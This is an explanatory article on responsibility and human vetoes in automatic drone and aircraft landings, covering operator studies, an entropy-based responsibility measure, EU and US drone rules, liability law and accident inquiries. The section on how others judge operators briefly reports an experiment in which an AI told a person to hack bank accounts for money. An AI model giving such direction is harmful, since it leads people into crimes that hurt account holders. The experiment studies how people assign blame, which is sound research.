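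The m:N Working Group (2025), a NASA-hosted group on operations in which m people supervise N aircraft, heard results that mostly support having each operator supervise many aircraft. Julie Adams of Oregon State University presented a study with Wing of operators who had to keep drones away from other aircraft. Workload and situation awareness showed no major differences when operators covered between 10 and 24 of Wing's launch sites, and more aircraft did not reduce performance. However, when two conflicts with other aircraft occurred together, operators had their lowest overall workload but also poorer situation awareness. An operator can therefore have a low workload and still miss something important. The study did not test landing vetoes, which can have tighter time limits.

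Andy Lacher of NASA is more cautious. He told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) that an air traffic controller with 15 flights is managing one piece of airspace, while an operator with aircraft in several places has to understand each place separately. The two views are partly compatible. Adams also found that communication demands affected workload more than the number of aircraft did, and Lacher was especially concerned about operators who have to talk to several controllers at once, which Wing's operators seldom need to do.

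One remedy is to hand a faulty aircraft to a second operator, who can give it full attention. Mike Politowicz described this plan for NASA's Langley centre at the same meeting. It could work well for a drone that is cruising or hovering, but on Watchkeeper's 42-second final approach, explaining the problem to the second operator could use up most of the time available for a veto.

The commands available to these supervisors also vary. Wing says individual flights need no human interaction because the aircraft check their own health and respond to faults while the operator oversees the whole service area. Zipline's waiver requires preset emergency actions, such as returning, descending or holding position, and allows manual flying when necessary. Amazon demonstrated a remote abort to the FAA on the MK27 in 2020, according to PaxEx.Aero. On later flights, its operators oversee the aircraft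 while onboard software handles most of the avoidance of other aircraft. None of this shows that an operator at any of the three companies can stop a touchdown in its last seconds.

Makers of pilotless passenger aircraft face the same choice with people on board. Wisk, an American company owned by Boeing, and EHang, a Chinese one, both rely on ground staff to intervene and give passengers no flight controls. A passenger might be the first to see someone on the landing pad, but frightened passengers might also stop many good landings. A button that alerts the ground supervisor would let passengers warn of danger without giving them a veto.

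### Partial vetoes

A designer can give the operator a partial veto, letting them reject the landing site but not interrupt the touchdown. In the UH-1 helicopter tests, the pilot's useful interventions were about the choice of site, so this veto would have kept most of their benefit.

A drone making a contingency landing could hover at 30 metres and send the operator a picture of the chosen spot. If the operator did not reject it within 15 seconds, the drone would descend, relying on its own detectors. After a rejection, it would go to the next-best site. The designer would have to limit rejections, because each one uses battery power, and have the drone skip the question when the battery is critical. The veto adds protection, but the drone still needs good detection because it has to choose alone when the link is down.

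Another option is to let the operator order only a go-around. The system flies the climb, and the onboard computer rejects the order if the aircraft lacks the power or height to carry it out. This limit would have let WK050, the Watchkeeper whose pilot cut the engine at 40 feet, continue its go-around. The operator could keep the ability to stop the motors on the ground, where it might have prevented the MK30's unplanned climb in February 2025.

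The weakness of this design is that a computer that is wrong about the aircraft's state may refuse a good order. If WK006's computer had refused go-arounds after it falsely detected touchdown, the crew would have lost the command that could probably have saved the aircraft. The computer should therefore accept a go-around order when an independent height reading shows the aircraft well above the ground.

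An operator with dozens of aircraft may find a veto over the whole fleet more useful than one for each aircraft. A single command could stop further launches and hold every returning aircraft short of its landing pad. This would help when several aircraft share a fault, and the operator would not have to find the right drone among 100. But the waiting aircraft will run low on power at about the same time. Before using the command, the operator needs to see how long each can hold and whether there are enough alternative sites for those that must land first.

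## Measuring the operator's share in the outcome

An operator who supervises 100 delivery drones may be formally in charge of every landing yet change almost none of them. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish a person's duties (role responsibility) from their actual influence on the outcome (causal responsibility). They propose measuring causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. Their example is a weapon that identifies targets automatically under human supervision, but the method also works for landings.

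An operator's duties can differ from their influence over the outcome. An organisation may make an operator answerable for safe landings but require a supervisor's approval for every abort. An operator with full authority may be unable to follow what the system is doing. An operator who can stop any landing may rarely need to, because the system seldom makes a mistake.

### Entropy and the formula

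The measure uses entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, a one-in-eight event carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by how often each outcome occurs:

H = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible outcomes

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If 97 per cent of approaches end in a touchdown and 3 per cent in a go-around, the entropy is only about 0.19 bits, because anyone who guesses "touchdown" will nearly always be right.

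Someone who knows what the automatic system decided can usually predict the outcome even better. The uncertainty that still remains, on average, is the conditional entropy, H(Z|Y). Here Z is the outcome and Y is everything the automation measured, inferred and chose. The operator's share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Douer and Meyer assume that the human's contribution is the only source of randomness inside the combined system, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The numerator also equals H(Z,Y) − H(Y), where H(Z,Y) is the joint entropy of the outcome and the automation's part. Some of their later papers misprint this expanded form by subtracting the wrong entropy, so anyone applying the measure should use the 2018 version.

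### The share in each kind of landing

Suppose the outcome is either "land" or "go around". In a manual landing with no computer advice, knowing the automation's part does not help predict the outcome, so the remaining uncertainty equals the total uncertainty and the operator scores 1. In a fully automatic landing, the system's decision determines the outcome, so no uncertainty remains and the operator scores 0. If every approach ended in a touchdown, the total uncertainty would be zero and the measure would be undefined.

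Automatic landing with a veto falls between these extremes. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, the system proposes to land in 98 per cent of approaches and always carries out its own aborts in the other 2 per cent. The operator vetoes 1 per cent of the proposed landings, and nobody could predict these vetoes from the system's data.

The aircraft lands in 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 of approaches and goes around in the other 0.0298. The total uncertainty is therefore:

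0.9702 × log₂(1/0.9702) + 0.0298 × log₂(1/0.0298) = 0.1934 bits

When the system aborts, the outcome is certain. Uncertainty remains only in the 98 per cent of approaches where it proposes to land:

0.98 × [0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01)] = 0.98 × 0.0808 = 0.0792 bits

The operator's share is 0.0792 / 0.1934, or about 0.41. The table repeats the calculation for operators who veto less often.

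| Proposed landings vetoed | Approaches ending in a go-around | Total uncertainty (bits) | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98% | 0.1934 | 0.0792 | 0.41 |
| 0.5% | 2.49% | 0.1681 | 0.0445 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 2.10% | 0.1469 | 0.0112 | 0.08 |
| None | 2.00% | 0.1414 | 0 | 0 |

Operators with the same veto button can therefore have very different influence on the outcome. In 10,000 approaches, the operator in the first row orders 98 of the 298 go-arounds, while the operator in the third row orders about 10 of 210. An operator who never uses the veto gets the same score as one who has no veto.

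A veto counts towards the operator's share only if it changes the outcome. If an operator presses the button in 1 per cent of proposed landings but half the commands arrive too late to prevent touchdown, the share is 0.26, compared with 0.41 if all arrived in time. A slow radio link can therefore reduce an operator's influence even when their duties and behaviour stay the same.

### Why a high share can be worthless

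An operator who vetoed 1 per cent of proposed landings at random would also score 0.41. The measure shows how much the operator affects the outcome, but not whether the effect is good. The operators in the earlier break-even calculation stopped 60 per cent of failing landings and 1 per cent of good ones. With the same 2 per cent of automatic aborts, their share is 0.42 if one proposed landing in 1,000 would fail and 0.41 if one in 100,000 would, but their veto is far less likely to be worthwhile in the second case.

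Conversely, a useful operator can score 0. If an operator vetoes a landing whenever the system's own wind reading shows a crosswind above 15 knots, anyone who knows the reading can predict every veto, so no uncertainty remains. A score of 0 makes sense for judging whether a line of software could replace the operator, but it is misleading for judging who stopped the landing. An operator with an independent source of information, such as a direct view of the runway, could score higher.

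The measure also requires the underlying probabilities to be known and stable. If fog makes the system abort 10 per cent of approaches instead of 2 per cent, while the operator still vetoes 1 per cent of proposed landings, the operator's share drops from 0.41 to 0.15 because the system now causes many more go-arounds. Pooling different periods can also mislead. If an operator vetoes 0.1 per cent of proposed landings in one half of the year and 1.9 per cent in the other, the pooled share is 0.41, but the shares for the two halves are 0.08 and 0.56.

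Rare vetoes are hard to measure. An operator who vetoes 0.1 per cent of proposed landings in the long run has a 37 per cent chance of vetoing none in a sample of 1,000, and would then score 0. Douer and Meyer advise repeating the calculation over time to see whether the result stabilises, and testing how much it depends on uncertain inputs.

Their model also leaves out time, so it can give management by consent and management by exception the same score. Equal scores are reasonable only if the operator always decides before the deadline, because an operator's silence stops the action under management by consent but lets it proceed under management by exception.

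### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people take on the share that the formula predicts. In the first experiment, 60 students played a factory inspector who had to spot defective items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller. The heights of defective and intact items overlapped, and the researchers varied the overlap to make the task easier or harder. An automatic classifier also showed a red light for "defective" or a green one for "intact". Each student made 100 decisions with a classifier that was right 87 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 69 per cent of the time. Only the last 50 decisions with each classifier counted.

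In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two versions of the accurate classifier. One flagged 99.6 per cent of defective items but also 65 per cent of intact ones.

The calculated share in the table is the share a perfectly rational person would have. The measured share is calculated with the same formula from what the students did. For felt responsibility, the students answered questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they had contributed compared with the classifier.

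| Experiment | Student's task | Classifier | Calculated | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Harder | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| First | Harder | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Harder | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Harder | Accurate but over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

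The formula predicted well which groups would have more influence, with a correlation of 0.98 between the calculated and measured averages. But students who had the harder task and the accurate classifier, the combination most like supervising a mature landing system, took on nearly four times the calculated share. In the first experiment, their extra influence made the results worse than if they had simply followed the light, much as false vetoes can.

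Landing operators may behave differently from the students, who saw a defective item in 40 per cent of trials and learned at once whether they had been right. An operator who almost never sees a failure may do too little instead of too much.

How responsible the students felt closely followed their measured responsibility, with a correlation of 0.94 between the averages. However, their feeling of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed. Operators who hear that their landing system is excellent might therefore feel less responsible, even if their influence has not changed.

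In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of choices affects how responsible people feel. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

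Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who could select from two, four or six, and responsibility did not differ among these larger sets. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of all decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A landing veto also offers only two choices, letting the landing continue or stopping it, but both can be viable. The result suggests that an operator could feel responsible with a single button, provided that pressing it can lead to a safe go-around. If the button usually takes effect too late, the operator's position is closer to that of the participants with one action.

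### How other people judge the operator

Managers and investigators may judge an operator's influence differently from the operator. In Douer and Meyer (2022), *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, 30 pairs of students did the harder version of the factory task. One student made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. The active students rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the less accurate classifier and 2.5 with the more accurate one. The observers' rating of the same students fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. The observers knew that the second classifier was better but lowered their ratings too little.

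Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert at a working dairy in Israel that tells the operator when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. About 99.98 per cent of alerts are correct. Cleaning a container that still holds milk costs the dairy about 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary check costs 750. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for obeying it and about 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore always to obey, which gives the operator a calculated share of 0 in the outcome.

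Douer and colleagues then described a case in which a worker obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. One respondent, a control-room operator, thought the worker had little responsibility for the loss. The other four, the shift supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and a production worker, held the worker largely or fully responsible. Five answers can only illustrate how people assign responsibility, but an operator who correctly trusted a reliable landing system could be blamed in the same way after a rare crash.

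Larger studies of other tasks have had similar results. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people each read about a car that suddenly signalled its driver to take over and then crashed. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less. They also did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer, even when the driver's mind had simply wandered while supervising the car for a long time.

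In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, in one version by hacking bank accounts, and the person carried out the hacking. Participants judged the person to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than the AI. Such experiments measure what people think, so they can't show how much influence the person had. They give an operating organisation a reason to measure its operators' influence before an accident, when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

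### Judging one particular landing

An inquiry has to judge a single landing, and an average over thousands of landings may not describe it. An operator with a yearly share of 0.08 may have had complete control over the landing that crashed, while one with a share of 0.41 may have had none because the link was down.

The usual alternative is a counterfactual test. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes this as asking whether the outcome would have happened if the person had acted differently. WK050, the Watchkeeper whose pilot cut the engine at 40 feet, would otherwise have completed its go-around, so the pilot's action changed the outcome. The two Amazon drones cut their own power high above the ground, and no operator command could have changed the outcome once the motors had stopped.

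The test does not divide responsibility into shares, because several people can pass it for the same crash. WK006 crashed after its crew selected Master Override, the computer registered a touchdown in the air, and nobody aborted. Changing any one of these would probably have saved the aircraft. One model that Douer and Meyer discuss gives a person a score of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's action decisive. The pilot of WK050 scores 1 because no other change was needed. An operator who fails to veto a bad landing while the link is down scores 1/2, because one change, a working link, would have made the operator's choice decisive. That score seems too high for someone who could not have stopped the aircraft.

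The result also depends on which alternative the inquiry considers. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compares an action with a specific alternative and considers the expected cost of each. An inquiry into a landing should ask whether the alternative was available in time and whether the operator had reason to choose it. The crew of WK006 could have aborted but had little reason to think that it would help.

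Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that their average measure cannot be calculated for a single past event. If the system alone determined the action, they put the human's contribution at zero. Otherwise, they propose separately measuring how much of the information behind the decision came from the human and how reasonable the decision was.

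In a worked example, a hazard is present 20 per cent of the time, and a warning system reports one. The warning alone would raise the probability of a hazard from 20 to 72 per cent, while the person's own observation alone would lower it from 20 to 1 per cent. Combining the two gives 8 per cent, so the person dismisses the warning, but the hazard turns out to be real. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's than to the system's, and the person's share of the information is 79 per cent. The decision still gets the highest score for reasonableness, because dismissing the warning had an expected value of 7.6 points and acting on it had one of −8.4.

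An inquiry could apply the same reasoning to an operator who ignored an alarm because the runway picture looked normal. However, the reasonableness score has a flaw: it changes with the units. The score is e^−d, where d is how far the expected value of the chosen action falls below that of the best one. If an operator's choice had an expected cost $100 higher than the best choice, the score is practically 0 calculated in dollars but 0.90 in thousands of dollars.

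The abort rule from the earlier expected-loss calculation avoids this problem because it uses a ratio of two losses, which is the same in any unit. To apply the rule, the inquiry has to estimate the chance of a failed landing from what the operator could see at the time, without taking the crash into account.

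## Assigning legal and professional responsibility

Under European law, an unmanned flight counts as autonomous when the pilot cannot intervene. Adding or removing a veto can therefore change which rules apply to a landing and who is responsible if it goes wrong.

### When a landing is legally autonomous

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which contains the EU's operating rules for civil unmanned aircraft, defines an autonomous operation as one in which "an unmanned aircraft operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The secretariat of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses nearly the same test in its guidance. According to SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), that guidance describes an autonomous unmanned aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight".

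A fully automatic landing meets both definitions, and an automatic landing with veto meets neither. The aircraft's abilities don't affect the classification, so a simple drone that flies a fixed route and cannot receive commands is autonomous, while one that picks its own landing site and avoids people is not, as long as the operator can abort the landing.

Some official explanations use "autonomous" differently from the EU regulation. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) describes an autonomous drone as one that copes with unforeseen emergencies by itself, with the help of artificial intelligence. ASTM International, a standards body, also defines autonomy by the ability and authority to choose a new course of action. By these descriptions, a drone with an abort button could still be autonomous. The regulation is the binding text in the EU, but a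 contract that uses the word should state which meaning applies.

Whether a drone is labelled automatic or autonomous affects which of the three categories of drone flight in EU law it may fly in. Flights in the "open" category need no prior approval, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms and normally stay within the pilot's sight. Flights in the "specific" category usually require an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying people. EASA allows automatic drones in all three categories but bars autonomous ones from the open category, because the checks on open-category drones are not thorough enough. An organisation that removed the veto from a 10-kilogram drone would therefore have to move its flights into the specific category, and its risk assessment would have to aim for the same level of safety as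 manned aviation.

A lost link turns an automatic landing with veto into a fully automatic one in practice, but it does not change the legal category. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, a pre-programmed emergency procedure, such as an automatic return after the link fails, is not an autonomous operation. EASA's guidance on the EU definition makes a similar exception.

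The definition does not specify how much time the pilot must have to intervene. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to abort and the aircraft is four seconds from the ground. The landing may not count as autonomous because the operator has a working button, even though nobody can stop it in time. An organisation that wants to lock the operator out for the last few seconds should ask its aviation authority how it would classify the flight.

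### The operator's duty to be able to direct the flight

In the open category, the annex to the EU regulation requires the remote pilot to be able to keep control of the aircraft, except when the link fails. The pilot must also end a flight that endangers people, property or other aircraft. For the specific category, the European Commission lists the skills a pilot needs, including managing automation, workload and handovers.

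EASA's *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* explains that a person who flies their own drone counts as both remote pilot and operating organisation. When a company operates the drone, it has its own duties and must normally name a remote pilot for each flight. If it flies autonomously in the specific category, it must instead allocate the pilot's duties among its people and procedures. Removing the veto therefore gives the company more duties to assign, such as checking the wind before the approach.

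In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The remote pilot in command holds an FAA certificate, has final authority over the flight and must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. An automatic landing satisfies this duty only if the pilot can interrupt it. The FAA can waive some parts of Part 107, but not this duty.

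Part 107 also limits each pilot to one aircraft at a time, but the FAA can waive that limit. With a waiver, a company can put one pilot in charge of dozens of drones. The pilot must still be able to direct each drone, even if they land too often for the pilot to check every landing. The main articles of the EU regulation set no general maximum number of aircraft per pilot, but in the specific category an authority can set one in the authorisation.

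These rules do not cover military aircraft such as Watchkeeper, which have their own regulators.

### Part 108 and the move from pilots to organisations

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would cover routine flights beyond the operator's sight by aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms). Congress had given the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication in August 2025 to issue a final rule, but the agency missed that deadline on 7 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A day later, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Until a final rule takes effect, companies have to rely on the existing rules, waivers and exemptions.

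The FAA's proposed Part 108 would "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", in the agency's words, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). Each company would appoint an operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all its aircraft. Part 107 uses almost the same words about the remote pilot in command, who directs one flight, whereas the supervisor may not be watching any of the company's flights. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) adds that the supervisor would answer for whether the staff's training was adequate.

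A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and is the closest equivalent to the operator of an automatic landing. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, flight coordinators would "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary", and neither they nor the supervisor would need a pilot certificate. A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience on the same make and model in the previous 12 months. Hours alone are weak evidence that someone can use a veto well. The pilot of WK006, the Watchkeeper that crashed in fog in 2015, had flown the aircraft for just under 50 hours without learning how its computer detected a landing.

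The published descriptions differ on whether every flight would need a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists one as a requirement for companies with an operating certificate, which covers higher-risk flights. DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. On that reading, the manufacturer could, with the FAA's acceptance, decide that nobody needs to watch a landing. The instructions would also affect how many aircraft one coordinator could supervise, and the FAA would assess case by case any proposal to fly several drones at once.

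Part 108 would prohibit flying the aircraft with a stick, pedals or a throttle. A coordinator could use buttons or a touchscreen only for simple commands, such as a change of height or heading. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to the three landing arrangements.

| Arrangement | EU Regulation 2019/947 | US Part 107 | Proposed US Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual landing | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
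| Automatic landing with veto | Allowed in all three categories | Allowed if the pilot can direct the aircraft | Apparently allowed, using simple commands |
| Fully automatic landing | Allowed only in the specific and certified categories | Not allowed | Possibly allowed if the manufacturer's instructions require no coordinator |

Many companies objected to the ban on manual control, arguing that it would remove human intervention as a last safeguard and halt operations that depend on skilled pilots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The objection is sound when a pilot has to take over. After the AR5's engines stopped near Lydd, an external pilot saved it by landing it by hand, whereas an aircraft built to the proposed rule would have had to land itself. But the objection does not apply to a go-around button, which would give the coordinator a veto without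 manual control.

The proposal would also give the supervisor final authority but put the abort button in the coordinators' hands. A coordinator who has to ask the supervisor before aborting could run out of time to veto the landing. The company should give coordinators standing permission to abort and hold the supervisor accountable for their training and workload.

### Who pays when a landing hurts someone

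A pilot or company that breaks an aviation rule can be fined or lose a certificate. Separate law covers compensation for victims, and the landing arrangement affects which party a victim is likely to claim against.

After an accident in a manual landing, the first question is whether the operator flew carelessly. If so, and the operator was an employee, the employer usually has to pay for the damage in both Europe and the United States. In a fully automatic landing, the operator cannot steer badly or miss a veto, so claims focus on the company's preparations and the manufacturer's design. An automatic landing with veto allows both kinds of claim, because a software fault may have started the accident and the operator may have failed to stop it.

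Some countries make the company liable even if nobody was careless. In Germany, for example, the keeper of an aircraft has to compensate people on the ground for injuries and damaged property, and this would still apply if the operator had no veto.

The authority that approved an aircraft rarely pays damages after an accident. The US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that accident victims could not sue the government over the FAA's allegedly negligent certification of airliners. EU law makes EASA liable in principle for damage its staff cause while performing their duties, but claimants must meet a demanding legal test. Approval therefore does little to relieve the company or the manufacturer of responsibility.

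### Software under the EU's new product liability directive

The EU's product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. Two drones in the same fleet could therefore fall under different rules.

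A person injured by a defective landing system must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include flight logs and software specifications.

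Under the directive, a third party's failure does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Suppose faulty software lands a drone on a bystander, causing €200,000 of damage, and the operator carelessly missed an alarm. The manufacturer still owes the bystander the full €200,000. If a court put the operator's share at 30 per cent, the manufacturer might then recover €60,000 from the operating organisation under national law. A veto can therefore affect how the companies divide the damages, but not how much the victim can claim from the manufacturer.

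The manufacturer also remains responsible for software updates while it controls them. If its update introduces a fault, it cannot escape liability by showing that the software was sound when it was sold. The two Amazon MK30 crashes in Oregon, though outside the EU, followed such an update.

A company that changes the landing software or its settings may be treated as the aircraft's manufacturer. The directive applies this rule to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Disabling an automatic abort could qualify if the original risk assessment did not foresee the change and it made the aircraft more dangerous. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, which could protect volunteers who contribute to PX4 or ArduPilot. The exemption does not protect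 a company that builds the same software into a drone it sells.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for the defective product itself or for property used only for work. A delivery company that loses a drone therefore has to rely on its contract with the manufacturer or on its insurance.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and many states let a jury divide fault between the manufacturer and the operator. In some states, the operator's carelessness can then reduce what the manufacturer pays the victim. Makers of military aircraft have a further defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A manufacturer would therefore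 have a much stronger defence if it had told the armed forces everything it knew about a risky override.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can end up taking the blame, even if they had little control. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

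One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light in the control room showed only that a valve had received the command to close, and the operators did not realise that it was stuck open. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying manually, which they suddenly had to do.

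The same could happen to an operator with a landing veto. An organisation might add an abort button that it knows nobody can use in time, so that it can claim a human is in control. After a crash, the log would record that the operator had a button and did not press it. The earlier experiment on blame for car crashes makes this worry more plausible.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. It can also be hard to tell a scapegoat from a person who failed at a real task. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. The driver could have braked in time, but the company had given one person a monotonous task that people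 are known to do badly.

### The case for one accountable person

If a software team, a manufacturer, a regulator and a crew share responsibility, each can blame the others. Making one named person responsible gives that person a reason to look for problems and the authority to refuse a flight. It also settles who decides when two safety rules conflict and there is no time for discussion.

Britain's armed forces adopted this approach after a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review criticized how diffuse responsibility for airworthiness had become. The Ministry of Defence then appointed "duty holders", named individuals who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they oversee.

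*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. That person can be a designer or manager rather than the operator at the screen. A fully automatic landing can therefore meet this condition if a named manager understood the evidence and approved landing without a veto, while an automatic landing with a veto can fail it if the operator does not know what the override removes.

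Elish's argument is therefore compatible with making one person accountable, provided that the organisation chooses someone with the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome.

### How the Watchkeeper inquiries divided the causes

British service inquiries look for the causes of an accident and ways to prevent another. They do not assign blame or legal liability, so their findings are only indirect evidence of who should be held responsible for a crash. The findings do show whether investigators looked for causes beyond the actions of the person most directly involved.

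The inquiry into WK006 examined the crew's choice of Master Override, as well as problems with the software, documents and training, and with how information about WK031's crash had spread. On Elish's account, the crew would be likely to take the blame for such a failure, but the inquiry attributed much of it to other causes.

It also shows a weakness in relying on one accountable person. The captain had authority over the landing but did not know how the computer detected touchdown. The manufacturers knew this but had no say in that afternoon's flight. The official responsible for the type's airworthiness could have pressed for changes or limits but had not heard about the problem. Holding any one of them solely accountable would have achieved little unless that person could also learn what the others knew.

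The WK031 inquiry put the fault in the design because the software had followed its specification. The crew's override still mattered, and an inquiry can recognise the designer's part without reducing the crew's.

WK050 is the closest of the three to Elish's pattern. The official report named the pilot's engine cut as the cause, and its published version explained the pilot's mistake much more fully than the computer's. But the pilot did have enough control to save the aircraft, by leaving the engine running. The pilot did not have an accurate idea of where the aircraft was, and the people who designed the alert and trained the crew share responsibility for that.

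In all three cases, a person had a command that could change the outcome but misunderstood the state of the aircraft or the effect of the command. An organisation that gives someone such a command should be accountable for whether they can understand it.

### Allocating each power

The table below is a starting point for an organisation that uses automatic landing with veto. It covers professional responsibility within and between organisations, but a court may divide legal liability differently. "Captain" means the person in charge of the crew, who on a small team may also be the operator.

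| Power | Who holds it | Information and time needed | Who answers for using it | Who answers for not using it | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the landing | Operator | Wind, fuel, link, site and alternatives, before the approach begins | Operator, if it broke a limit; organisation, if the limit was wrong | Operator, if waiting used up the fuel or battery reserve | Conditions, settings and software version |
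| Abort (the veto) | Operator, without asking permission | Clear alarm and an independent view, above the decision height | Organisation, unless the operator was reckless | Operator, if warned in time; otherwise organisation or manufacturer | Times of alarm, command and aircraft response |
| Abort automatically | Onboard computer | Sensors that do not all fail for the same reason | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, unless someone overrode the check | Check that failed and sensor readings |
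| Override an automatic abort | Captain, with a second opinion if time allows | List of the checks it removes; fuel and time left for other options | Captain, if properly informed; otherwise organisation or manufacturer | Captain, only if going around was clearly more dangerous | Reason, advice received and when the override ends |
| Take over | Trained pilot with a suitable link | View of the aircraft and enough height to recover | Pilot, if properly trained; otherwise organisation | Pilot, if available and warned; otherwise organisation | Who had control, and from when |
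| Cut the engine | Operator, with a second press in the air | Independent height, and the position of people below | Operator, if the display was right; otherwise manufacturer | Operator, only if the danger to people was clear | Height, position and both presses |
| Remove the veto or release new software | Named senior manager | Failure rates, trial results and remaining hazards, with time to reject them | The same manager | The same manager, if the evidence called for a change | Evidence, objections and signature |

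The column on information and time comes before the columns on responsibility because responsibility depends on what information and time were available. Suppose an alarm first sounds when a Watchkeeper is 3 metres above the runway, too low for most operators to abort in time. The operator should not be held responsible for failing to veto the landing. The organisation should be held responsible if it relied on a veto at that height, and so should the manufacturer if an onboard check could have caught the fault.

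The organisation should normally accept the consequences of false vetoes. An operator who expects punishment for every unnecessary go-around will hesitate when one is needed. Aviation regulators use the term "just culture" for a policy of not punishing staff for honest mistakes consistent with their training, while still not tolerating gross negligence. The organisation still has to count false vetoes and try to reduce them.

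More than one party can be responsible for a single intervention. In the WK050 engine cut, the pilot should answer for pressing the button without checking the height, and the designer for letting a single press stop an engine in flight. In the WK006 override, the captain should answer for not considering a delay, and the organisation for reference cards and manuals that hid the danger.

The records have to show who was on duty and what the operator could have done. According to the FAA's summary of Part 108, the records a company would keep include each flight's path, landing location and assigned staff. The company would also have to report unplanned landings, lost communication and property damage above $500. The summary does not mention recording the times of alarms and commands, or what was on the screen. If a company kept only the listed records, it could name the coordinator after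 a crash but could not show how long that person had to act.
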